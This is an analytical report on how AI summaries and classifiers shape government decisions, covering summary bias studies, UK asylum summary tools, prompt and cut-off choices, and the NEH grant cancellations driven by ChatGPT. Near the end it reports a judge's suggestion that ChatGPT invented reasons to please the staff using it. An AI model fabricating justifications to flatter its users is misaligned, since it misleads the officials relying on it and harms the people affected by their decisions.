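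Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds by 76 per cent compared with a setting of 0.7. Summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, whereas the odds for Llama 3.3 70B were 39 times higher. The newest models, which the researchers tested in March 2025, tended to generalise more than their predecessors.

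The study didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some of them may have been. A change of tense is often harmless, but a new recommendation is more serious, because scientists may have left it out on purpose when the evidence was too weak. A minister who reads one in a briefing can't tell that the software added it. This goes a step further than what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, because policy advice has replaced the scientists' doubts.

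### Care records and child-welfare notes

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Rickman then had two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender difference on any measure. Gemma's summaries included more about physical and mental health problems when the person was a man, and understated women's needs more often. A council that used Gemma's summaries to allocate care might therefore give women less of it. The council would have to run the swap test itself to find this bias, because social workers never see the same person's record with the gender changed and so would not notice it from the summaries.

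The second study came from a large child-welfare agency in Canada that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. Each family has a plan with activities, such as a parent learning to control anger. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1, a case note and one activity from the plan. They prompted it to summarise the note and then decide, from that summary, whether the family was making progress. The model can run on an ordinary computer, so the records never had to leave the agency's control.

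One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 families and labelled them by hand. The team compared these labels with the model's using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.60 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, but 0.40 for those that lasted 233 to 387 days and 0.47 for the longest. The agency most wanted to understand the long cases, and in these the model was somewhat more likely to report progress where the researcher found none. The test can't show whether the summaries left out relevant facts or the model misinterpreted the facts they included, and a larger model might have done better on both.

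Another problem was that the prompt covered only the goals already in the plan, which a better model would not have solved. In the longest cases, families often ran into difficulties that the plan hadn't foreseen. A parent might be under house arrest, for example, and unable to visit a child. Notes about the arrest didn't mention the planned activity, so the human labeller marked them as irrelevant too. A caseworker who read only the notes marked relevant would miss the most important news in the file.

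### How readers respond

A distorted summary does harm only if it influences somebody. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the results, which covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary. The researchers had preregistered the experiment by publishing their main hypotheses in advance.

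The summaries moved people's attitudes by just under 0.4 points on a six-point scale, towards the benefits or harms they described. Summaries of the harms also shifted people's intentions and policy support by about a third of a point, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. Summaries of the benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and both kinds had more influence on people who trusted AI.

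These effects are modest, but the summaries contained nothing that wasn't also on the page, and participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The one-sided emphasis alone was enough to influence them, even with the opposing evidence in view. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary summaries are slanted.

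The order of reading also matters. In a preregistered experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026, *First Impressions*) showed 278 people an AI summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four products. The summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if people read it first, but only by about 0.4 if they had already read the reviews. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first or second. People who read the summary first could therefore still change their minds when they read the reviews. Everybody in the experiment read both, but an official with a full caseload may stop at the summary.

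People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it changed their opinion more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. Telling officials to be sceptical of AI may not help much if they already think they are discounting it.

The largest effect comes from the latest version of the study by Alessa and colleagues, which added a test of buying decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Of those who read the summaries, 84 per cent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the original reviews. The researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive, so the 32-percentage-point gap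 is closer to a worst case than an average.

In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, found that AI summaries of polarised online discussions made the two sides look more balanced than they were. When the summaries showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, readers conformed more to the majority. A ministry that summarises responses to a public consultation faces the same choice between making opinion look too balanced and encouraging readers to follow the majority.

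Summaries can also help people think. In two preregistered experiments reported in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026), people wrote better comments on a discussion after seeing an AI summary of it. However, they also participated less, and their comments came to resemble the summary.

None of these experiments tested officials. The participants judged products, health topics and online discussions, and they had no case file to check and did not have to justify their judgements to anyone. Caseworkers may be harder to influence, because they usually know their subject and may have to justify their decisions on appeal. In the search experiment, favourable summaries had less influence on people who knew the subject. But officials who work from AI summaries, as some of the UK Home Office's asylum caseworkers have done, are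 likely to see the summary first and may not read much else. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, summaries had the most influence when people read them first.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

A careful reader may notice that a false statement in a summary contradicts something else, or can check it against the file, but an omission gives the reader nothing to check. Page references only help readers verify facts that the summary includes. A caseworker who searched the disability file for "lie down" could find the physiotherapist's note in seconds, but would first need a reason to search for it.

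Spot checks don't help much either. If the decisive note is on one of 140 pages, reading 14 pages at random gives only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Comparing two summaries is more promising. If each omits the note 40 per cent of the time, and the omissions are independent, both will omit it only 16 per cent of the time. In practice that figure is likely to be higher, because the same prompt shapes both summaries. Two models asked about walking distance may both omit a note about recovery.

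Readers also usually feel that nothing is missing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people judged that they had enough information in 89.3 per cent of cases when the summary and the reviews agreed, and in 80.6 per cent when the two contradicted each other. An official who reads only the summary has less warning than these readers did, because they can't see where it contradicts its sources.

An omission doesn't always lead to a worse decision. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied chatbots that had stored a user's preference for short answers and left out important points as a result. A second model, playing a user without expertise, then made a plan from each answer. The share of harmful plans rose from 20 per cent to at most 23 per cent, because the second model filled many of the gaps from its own knowledge. Experienced officials can also fill gaps from general knowledge. A caseworker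 may know that spinal conditions often vary from day to day, but can't work out from general knowledge that a particular claimant has to lie down for an hour.

### Human summaries as the baseline

Human summaries also leave things out, but they scored higher than a language model's in the best-known early comparison in government. In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, had its staff and a model summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know which summaries came from the model gave the staff 81 per cent of the available marks and the model 47 per cent. The model was Llama 2, released in 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

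Experts also did better in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, which compared AI summaries of medical articles with specialists' summaries in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in the specialists', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. The specialists are a demanding baseline, however, because they were writing for medical readers who rely on their care, while a clerk in a benefit office may have ten minutes for a 140-page file.

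People don't always summarise neutrally either. In Pastorino and Moosavi's data, about 53 per cent of the human-written summaries of political news imposed an angle, as did 31 per cent of those on health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both figures, but a ministry that replaced human summaries with AI ones would already have been reading some that imposed an angle.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues included no human-written summaries, so it can't show whether a person's summary, also limited to 20 bullets, would have caused fewer flips. A test in a benefit office would need that comparison, with some caseworkers reading the whole file, some reading a colleague's summary written under normal time pressure and some reading the tool's summary. It would also need to measure how often two caseworkers disagree after reading the same complete file. If they disagree in 25 per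 cent of cases, a flip rate of 30 per cent after an AI summary would be much weaker evidence of the summary's effect than it was for models that changed only 7 per cent of their decisions on rereading.

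## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two tools built on a language model. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office tried both on real cases in 2024. The published results provide some evidence about officials at work, which the experiments on summaries lacked.

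### From interview to decision

Suppose a woman claims asylum because police in her home town detained her for joining an opposition party. After a short screening interview, a caseworker questions her for about two hours, and the Home Office types up the recording. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and someone other than the interviewer may decide her claim.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights group Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, sets out the legal test for asylum claims. The caseworker first decides whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that would make her fear persecution, and that she does fear it. The caseworker then applies a lower standard of proof, asking whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would face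 persecution if she returned, and whether she could live safely in another part of the country. At both stages the caseworker must consider everything material, including the claimant's own account and the Home Office's published country notes.

Caseworkers use the summary tool after the interview, when they go back to the transcript. They can use the search tool before the interview and again when they write the decision. They type a question, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant country notes. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that these notes are themselves summaries, and that the Home Office is slow to update them.

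An omission in the summary can affect what the caseworker asks the search tool. Suppose that on page 31 the woman says police traced her uncle, a member of the same party, after he moved to the capital. The summary describes her detention accurately but leaves out the uncle. The caseworker asks the search tool whether ordinary party members can live safely in the capital, reads that most can, and refuses the claim. A caseworker who knew about the uncle would have asked whether the police pursue people who move.

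Some facts never come up in the asylum interview, so they are missing from the transcript. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that some caseworkers asked claimants to keep their answers short and didn't explore important facts properly. An earlier Home Office review found the same and attributed it to time pressure.

### The 2024 pilots

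The main evidence on the tools comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Each pilot ran in two decision-making units and compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who didn't. Both groups logged their own cases.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
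| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23-minute saving was 32 per cent of the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that review time fell from roughly 72 minutes to 49. With the search tool, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

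Technical specialists, who check the quality of casework, read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9 per cent because the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Even so, 23 per cent of users (about six of the 26 who replied to the survey) were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Most users (77 per cent) felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information.

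Users viewed the search tool somewhat more favourably. They said it gave them enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of users were confident that its answers reflected the country notes. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

For both tools, reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld similar proportions of those made with and without AI. They didn't attribute any of the faults they found to the summaries. The evaluators also interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none thought it had influenced their decisions.

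### What the pilots can show

The pilots are reasonable evidence that the tools save some time, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The Home Office chose units by availability rather than at random, and caseworkers reported their own times. The comparison group for summaries had only 15 people, so a few unusually slow readers could have shifted the average. The 23 minutes also excludes the time specialists spent checking every summary.

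That checking matters more for the finding on quality. Specialists removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot can't show what happens when a caseworker receives one. At most, it suggests that summaries do no obvious harm after a person has checked them against the transcript. The Home Office doesn't check every summary this way in live use.

Even for those summaries, the test could easily have missed a change in quality. If reviewers had checked every logged case and about half had passed, chance alone could have produced a gap of around 11 percentage points between the two groups. They checked only a sample, so they could have missed an even larger effect. The Home Office accepts that the numbers were too small to test fully whether effects differed between groups of claimants.

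The quality scores also have problems. Reviewers grade decisions from 1 to 5, and the top two grades count as satisfactory. Tuckett reports that senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' grading, but some units weren't making these checks. In the year to March 2025, which includes the whole pilot period, only 28 per cent of these second checks gave a satisfactory score. The barristers also argue that the Home Office measured the wrong thing and should have tested whether the tools picked out the material facts in each case. In the invented claim, a reviewer who read only the refusal letter would have no reason to ask about the uncle.

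However, decisions made without AI aren't a high standard to match. In the same year, reviewers rated 51 per cent of routinely sampled decisions as satisfactory and 7 per cent as wrong. Tuckett blames rushed recruitment, short training and pressure to meet targets, among other causes. A good summary might well help an inexperienced caseworker keep track of a long transcript, so a fair test has to measure improvements as well as harm.

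The interviews are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence. According to the evaluation, users felt that a summary couldn't influence a decision because it didn't replace any stage of the process. But Wang and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate how much summaries influence them.

### Reading less or reading faster

Ministers say that the summaries save time and that caseworkers still read everything. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. The barristers in the Open Rights Group opinion doubt that the summaries would save time if caseworkers had to read the whole transcript carefully to confirm each one.

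Caseworkers may have saved the 23 minutes without skipping any of the transcript. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. A caseworker who conducted the interview may only need reminding of it. The evaluation gives no figures on how much of the transcript people read, so it can't show how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping pages. The Home Office could find out by logging which pages caseworkers open.

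Checking the pilot's summaries was slower than it had to be because they had no references to the transcript, which the designers left out to keep the system simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search for the passages themselves. These may have been the most careful users, and page references would have helped them most.

### The rollout

The search tool reached every decision-making unit by July 2025. In the inspector's survey that summer, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had tried, 52 per cent agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information, and 15 per cent disagreed. Tuckett concluded that the search tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

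The inspectors also found that staff had misused ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing a document invented by AI in refusing a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether either official tool was involved.

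The summary tool took longer to introduce. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported in 2025 that the Home Office planned a full rollout by January 2026, but the tool did not become operational until 27 April. When an MP asked about error rates earlier that month, Norris (2026) replied in an *Asylum* answer with the figures from the 2024 pilot.

### 45 failures in 203 summaries

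In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported newer figures. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from the live service between April and July, and 45 (22 per cent) failed.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) takes these numbers from the Home Office's response to a freedom of information request about quality checks after the launch. A further 139 summaries passed. Specialists give a second review to any summary that fails or that somebody flags, and 30 of the 56 they reviewed again failed the second review. The totals don't quite add up. The passes and failures leave 19 summaries unexplained, and if all 19 had gone to a second review along with the failures, there would have been 64 second reviews rather than 56.

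In September 2026 the Home Office explained that specialists score each summary on five criteria but fail it only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which measures factual accuracy. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth points out that a low score for relevance can't by itself make a summary fail. The summary that omitted the uncle could therefore pass if the specialist still found it useful as an introduction to the case.

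The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that between 15 and 22 per cent of sampled summaries were unfit for use, compared with 9 per cent in the pilot. The 15 per cent figure counts only the 30 summaries that failed twice. The comparison doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because the two tests used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to have a summary withdrawn. The later test was more lenient about omissions, but it could fail an accurate summary that wasn't useful.

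It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. If they picked them at random, the true rate of first-stage failures probably lies between 17 and 28 per cent, however many summaries the tool has produced. If they looked for difficult cases, the overall rate could be much lower.

Open Rights Group says that the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of all summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months. That seems too high for the number of summaries, since only about 62,000 cases were waiting for a first decision in September 2025. But even if there were only 10,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked about 2 per cent of them, and at a failure rate of 22 per cent, more than 2,000 faulty summaries would have gone unchecked.

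Caseworkers don't seem to be catching many of these errors. They can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly warns that people under-report problems through voluntary channels, so the low number is weak evidence of the summaries' quality. It does show that the Home Office can't rely on the inbox to find errors. The regular quality checks on asylum decisions cover whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but not the summary itself.

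Specialists check the search tool even less. In April ministers told Parliament that expert testing was continuing, but by August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped.

The campaigners also question the promised gains in speed. Since April 2026, the Home Office has made about 42 per cent fewer first decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29 per cent. The tools may have contributed little to either change. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, which left fewer cases to decide, and caseworkers have been leaving at a high rate. Even so, saving minutes on each transcript doesn't guarantee a faster system.

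### Whether to tell claimants

Claimants or their lawyers can get the interview transcript and recording, and can correct the transcript. They don't see the AI summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. In *Asylum*, another written answer from April 2026, the department said that it gave claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants about its use of AI.

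The barristers think this is probably unlawful. In their view, fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI, explain how, and give them the output. They think the argument is strongest for the interview summary, because it contains sensitive information that the claimant is well placed to correct. They also think an inaccurate summary could breach data protection law if the claimant has no chance to correct it. No court has yet ruled on the two tools.

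The Home Office's position is reasonable if caseworkers read the whole transcript, because the summary is then little more than a working note and the claimant has already had a chance to correct the transcript. But if some caseworkers rely on the summary, they may not have read the transcript closely, including any corrections the claimant made. The dispute therefore depends largely on how caseworkers use the tool, which the pilots didn't establish.

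Showing claimants the summary would also be a good way to find omissions. The woman in the invented claim would notice within minutes that the summary left out her uncle, whereas a specialist would have to read the full transcript. But she might need an interpreter and a lawyer, and the extra step could easily take longer than the 23 minutes saved. A quicker option would be to send the summary with any refusal, so that her lawyer could compare it with the transcript before an appeal. This would not satisfy the barristers, who want claimants to be able to correct mistakes before the decision.

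Outsiders can't easily check the tools either. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) report that the Home Office refused to release the summary tool's prompt, so nobody outside knows which facts the tool is instructed to include. They also complain that caseworkers have no duty to verify the AI's output against the source. Their complaint is compatible with the minister's statement that caseworkers must read all the evidence, because a person can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

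The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools, but it hasn't published them. An MP asked whether it would publish these and the data protection assessments. Another minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Tapp, 2026), made no commitment to publish the data protection assessments. Campaigners have since obtained redacted versions of these. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, and the Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

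In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data regulator, found in June that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because the information concerned the development of policy. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, the ICO is now investigating another refusal to release information, this time about how staff use the tools and what training they received.

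### The inspector and the next evaluation

Tuckett's 2026 report devotes only one paragraph to AI, and the inspectors gathered their evidence before the summary tool's launch. According to Bot Mutiny, his office has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it plans next year's inspections. The office says it is aware of the concerns but won't confirm which topics it is considering until it publishes its priorities. The Home Office isn't planning an independent audit, on the grounds that the tools are still at an early stage.

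The department told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and that staff can't use the tools in isolation. It also said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. The pilot report of April 2025 is still the only full public evaluation.

Any new evaluation may soon be out of date. Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while WIRED describes it as GPT-4, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, but it might select different facts, as the models in Lee and colleagues' study did. Before switching, the Home Office could use the new model to summarise the same 203 interviews and ask specialists to mark both sets of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. It could also allow the specialists to fail a summary for leaving out an important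 fact.

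## Prompts, themes and cut-offs as policy choices

Whoever wrote the Home Office's undisclosed prompt chose which facts its asylum summaries should include, and that choice applies to every summary. In older computer systems, such choices were programmed as rules, and scholars of public administration described their effect on officials' discretion long before language models existed.

### From caseworkers to designers

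In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined how computers changed the work of Lipsky's front-line officials. They described three kinds of office. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the public and decide each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter the facts into software that guides them through the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, such as the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, the software decides routine cases from start to finish. Discretion then passes to the people who turn legislation into code, because they have to settle what the law leaves open.

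Suppose a law gives a smaller grant to students who live with their parents. A caseworker can consider the circumstances of a student who spends four nights a week at home, but a programmer has to decide beforehand how many nights count, and that decision applies to every student in the country. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes later research as similarly showing that decisions move to the earlier stage of system design, while information systems standardise procedure and tighten monitoring of staff.

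The advantages of the move are that two students in the same position get the same grant, a court can read the rule, and correcting a mistake once corrects it for everybody. The drawback is that an official can no longer do much for a student whose circumstances fit the rule badly.

A prompt decides less than a programmed rule. A manager who writes "include the relevant medical evidence" hasn't decided whether an hour's rest after walking is relevant. The model's training determines that case by case, without anyone having chosen the answer. Some of the caseworker's discretion therefore passes to the person who writes the prompt, and some is no longer visibly exercised by anyone.

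### What a cut-off decides

A cut-off contains a plainer value judgement than a prompt does, although it looks more technical. For the invented disability benefit, the office sends low-scoring claims to a fast queue and gives the others a full review. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims and the scores are accurate on average.

| Estimated chance of qualifying | Claims | Claimants who really qualify |
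|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |

For simplicity, suppose also that the fast queue refuses everyone and a full review always reaches the right answer. With a cut-off of 30 per cent, the office misses 80 people who qualify and gives full reviews to 160 who don't (false alarms). If it lowers the cut-off to 15 per cent, it misses only 40 people, but false alarms rise to 320. Finding each additional person who qualifies therefore requires four more unnecessary reviews. The woman with the spinal condition, who scored 20 per cent, is refused under the higher cut-off but gets a full review under the lower one.

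Let M be the harm of missing a person who qualifies and F the cost of an unnecessary review. For a claimant whose chance of qualifying is p, a full review is worthwhile if

p·M > (1 − p)·F

or, rearranged, if p is greater than F/(F + M). A cut-off of 30 per cent therefore treats a missed claimant as about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted review, and a cut-off of 15 per cent as about 5.7 times as bad. No statistician can find the right ratio in the data, because it depends on how much the office cares about each mistake.

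Often nobody discusses the ratio. If the office can afford only 400 full reviews, it will set the cut-off at 30 per cent, so the weight it gives to a missed claimant will depend on its staffing budget. A more accurate score would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the office would still have to weigh the remaining ones against each other.

### Four ways to read 63 documents

Policy advisers seldom use cut-offs, but they constantly sort material under headings. In thematic analysis, a standard method for this, an analyst labels passages with codes and then groups the codes into themes. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, applied thematic analysis in four ways to 63 United Nations documents about AI published between 2017 and 2024. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) gives their account of the results.

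| Method | Result | Where people used judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard for depth | Throughout |
| Topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together | 14 rough topics, without quotations | Interpreting the topics |
| Customised GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, grouped into 12 themes | Checking the codes and building the themes |
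| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations and 57 themes, later reduced to nine | Setting up the script and merging the themes |

The experts noticed implied relationships and unstated assumptions in the documents, while the models missed important context. Turobov and Coyle preferred the chat-window method because it let the experts spend their time interpreting the documents instead of extracting information. It still needed checking throughout, because the model sometimes produced spurious output or followed the instructions inconsistently.

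The researchers had to decide how to combine the script's themes, even though it looked like the most automatic of the methods that produced quotations. The script ran with fixed instructions and wrote its codes to a spreadsheet without anyone steering it. Because it analysed each document separately, it gave similar ideas slightly different names and produced 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then needed two more passes, one to merge themes and one to resolve the remaining overlaps. They wrote the criteria for both and checked the surviving themes against the codes and quotations.

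They call this step authorship because "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". Suppose the 57 themes had included facial recognition at borders, migrants' personal data and gaps in privacy law. Merging themes by legal right would put all three under privacy, while merging them by the people affected might produce a separate heading for migrants. A minister who saw only the nine final headings would learn that the documents discussed migrants in the second case but not in the first, although the software had found the same passages both times.

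All four methods found human rights, ethics, security, international cooperation and sustainable development, so these largest themes didn't depend on who did the merging, and "authorship" may be too strong a word for them. The merging criteria probably matter most for smaller subjects with no obvious heading. Researchers could measure this by merging the same 57 themes under several reasonable sets of criteria and counting how many final headings change.

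Analysts who work by hand also merge themes, usually without writing down how. Written criteria improve on this because a colleague can read them, object to them and rerun the analysis. Turobov and Coyle therefore treat their protocol as a governance document. It specifies the model's role, the steps and the format, and it requires a quotation for every code. They want a department's accountable officer to approve the method, so that the choice isn't left to whoever signs the software contract.

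The analysts used a 2024 model through a chat window, and it handled very long documents poorly. A current model could probably read all 63 together and produce far fewer duplicates. It would then merge the themes itself, and the criteria for merging would be unwritten unless the analysts put them in the prompt.

### Consult and the list of themes

The UK government's Consult tool does similar work on responses to public consultations. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, repeats the government's claim that Consult summarises and groups responses a thousand times faster than human analysts.

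Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials review and edit the list, and the software then assigns each reply to one or more of the agreed themes. In 2025 the Scottish Government became the first to use it on a live consultation, which drew more than 2,000 replies about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results, which the UK government described as nearly identical to the officials' own.

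Agreement of this kind is easiest to measure in the sorting. Suppose officials assign 100 replies to a theme about cost, and the software assigns 90, of which 76 are also on the officials' list. The software has found 76 per cent of the officials' replies, and 84 per cent of its own choices match theirs. A common measure called the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 76 / (100 + 90) = 0.80

A perfect match would score 1. Whether 0.80 is good depends on how closely two officials sorting the replies independently would agree, since people often disagree about the main point of a rambling paragraph.

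A high F1 score does not measure whether the list of themes was right. If 60 people write that a new licence would close the only clinic in their town, and the list has no theme for rural access, both the officials and the software will file those replies under cost or "other". Their labels will match, but the minister will not hear about the clinic. Testing the list requires comparing it with one written by analysts who have read a sample of the replies but haven't seen the software's proposals.

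Officials who approve a list the software has drafted are in a weaker position than those analysts. They can easily delete a bad theme, but a missing one is as hard to notice as an omission from a summary. In *Harder, better, faster, stronger*, Parker weighs the promised savings on £80 million of consultation analysis against what officials lose when they stop reading the responses. Officials would keep much of the saving if they read a few hundred responses at random before looking at the proposed themes. If one response in 50 mentioned rural clinics, a random sample of 200 would almost certainly include at least one that did.

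### A yes-or-no question about humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, funds books, archives, exhibitions and research. In April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, after staff from the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to help choose them. The judge's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) records in unusual detail how a ChatGPT prompt came to serve as policy.

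President Trump had ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff first rated the connection of its recent grants with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived in March. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

Fox took the grants that the agency's staff had marked as not applicable and looked for reasons to cancel them. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he acknowledged that he wasn't sure how the model understood the term. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

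The words "at all" worked like a very low cut-off. Almost any project about people has some connection with diversity, so the question was bound to produce few missed cases and many false alarms. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that promised an "inclusive" experience, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The length limit left no room for doubts or contrary evidence, so one project about the Holocaust and another about metalwork both reached the final list with a "yes" and a short reason.

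A different prompt could have defined DEI, asked how central it was to each project and allowed the answer "unclear". That would almost certainly have spared the whaling museum's grant. It wouldn't have made the cancellations lawful, because McMahon objected to cancelling any grant for its viewpoint, and treated the ratings by the agency's own staff as part of the same unconstitutional purpose.

By law, the agency's chair awards grants after advice from a council of experts. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the spreadsheet. He emailed DOGE to ask it to spare the grants whose listed reason showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The cancellation letters went out with McDonald's signature, typed by DOGE staff. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned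 Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still describes McDonald as having cancelled the grants on information from subordinates. McMahon found that McDonald had no real control over them.

McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled solely because the process had flagged them as DEI. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant, so a "yes" determined the outcome for those grants. A "no" was much less decisive, since DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, roughly 400 more than the 1,057, and the staff also wanted to remove grants simply because the previous administration had awarded them. People had therefore already decided what they wanted, and the tool supplied reasons quickly enough to apply that decision to more than a thousand projects within weeks.

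The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and refused to treat it and the government as separate actors under the constitution. She reasoned similarly about equal treatment. Fox hadn't told the model to disregard race, religion or sex, and in hundreds of cases the only reason it gave was that a project concerned Black people, Jewish people, women or another group. Fox defended some of these answers when lawyers questioned him.

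Under McMahon's reasoning, whoever configures a tool is responsible for how it interprets a vague term, so an agency can't leave "DEI" or "relevant" undefined and then disown the result. McMahon's explanation of the model's behaviour is less convincing. The opinion suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed what the staff wanted and invented reasons to please them. That is possible, but a literal reading of "at all" would explain many of the same answers. Giving the model the same descriptions with a neutral question would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

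The recipients could hardly have discovered any of this themselves. The letters they received cited the President's agenda and the terms of the grant, and didn't mention ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. The prompt became known only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Few people who lose a grant or a benefit can pay for a lawsuit on that scale.

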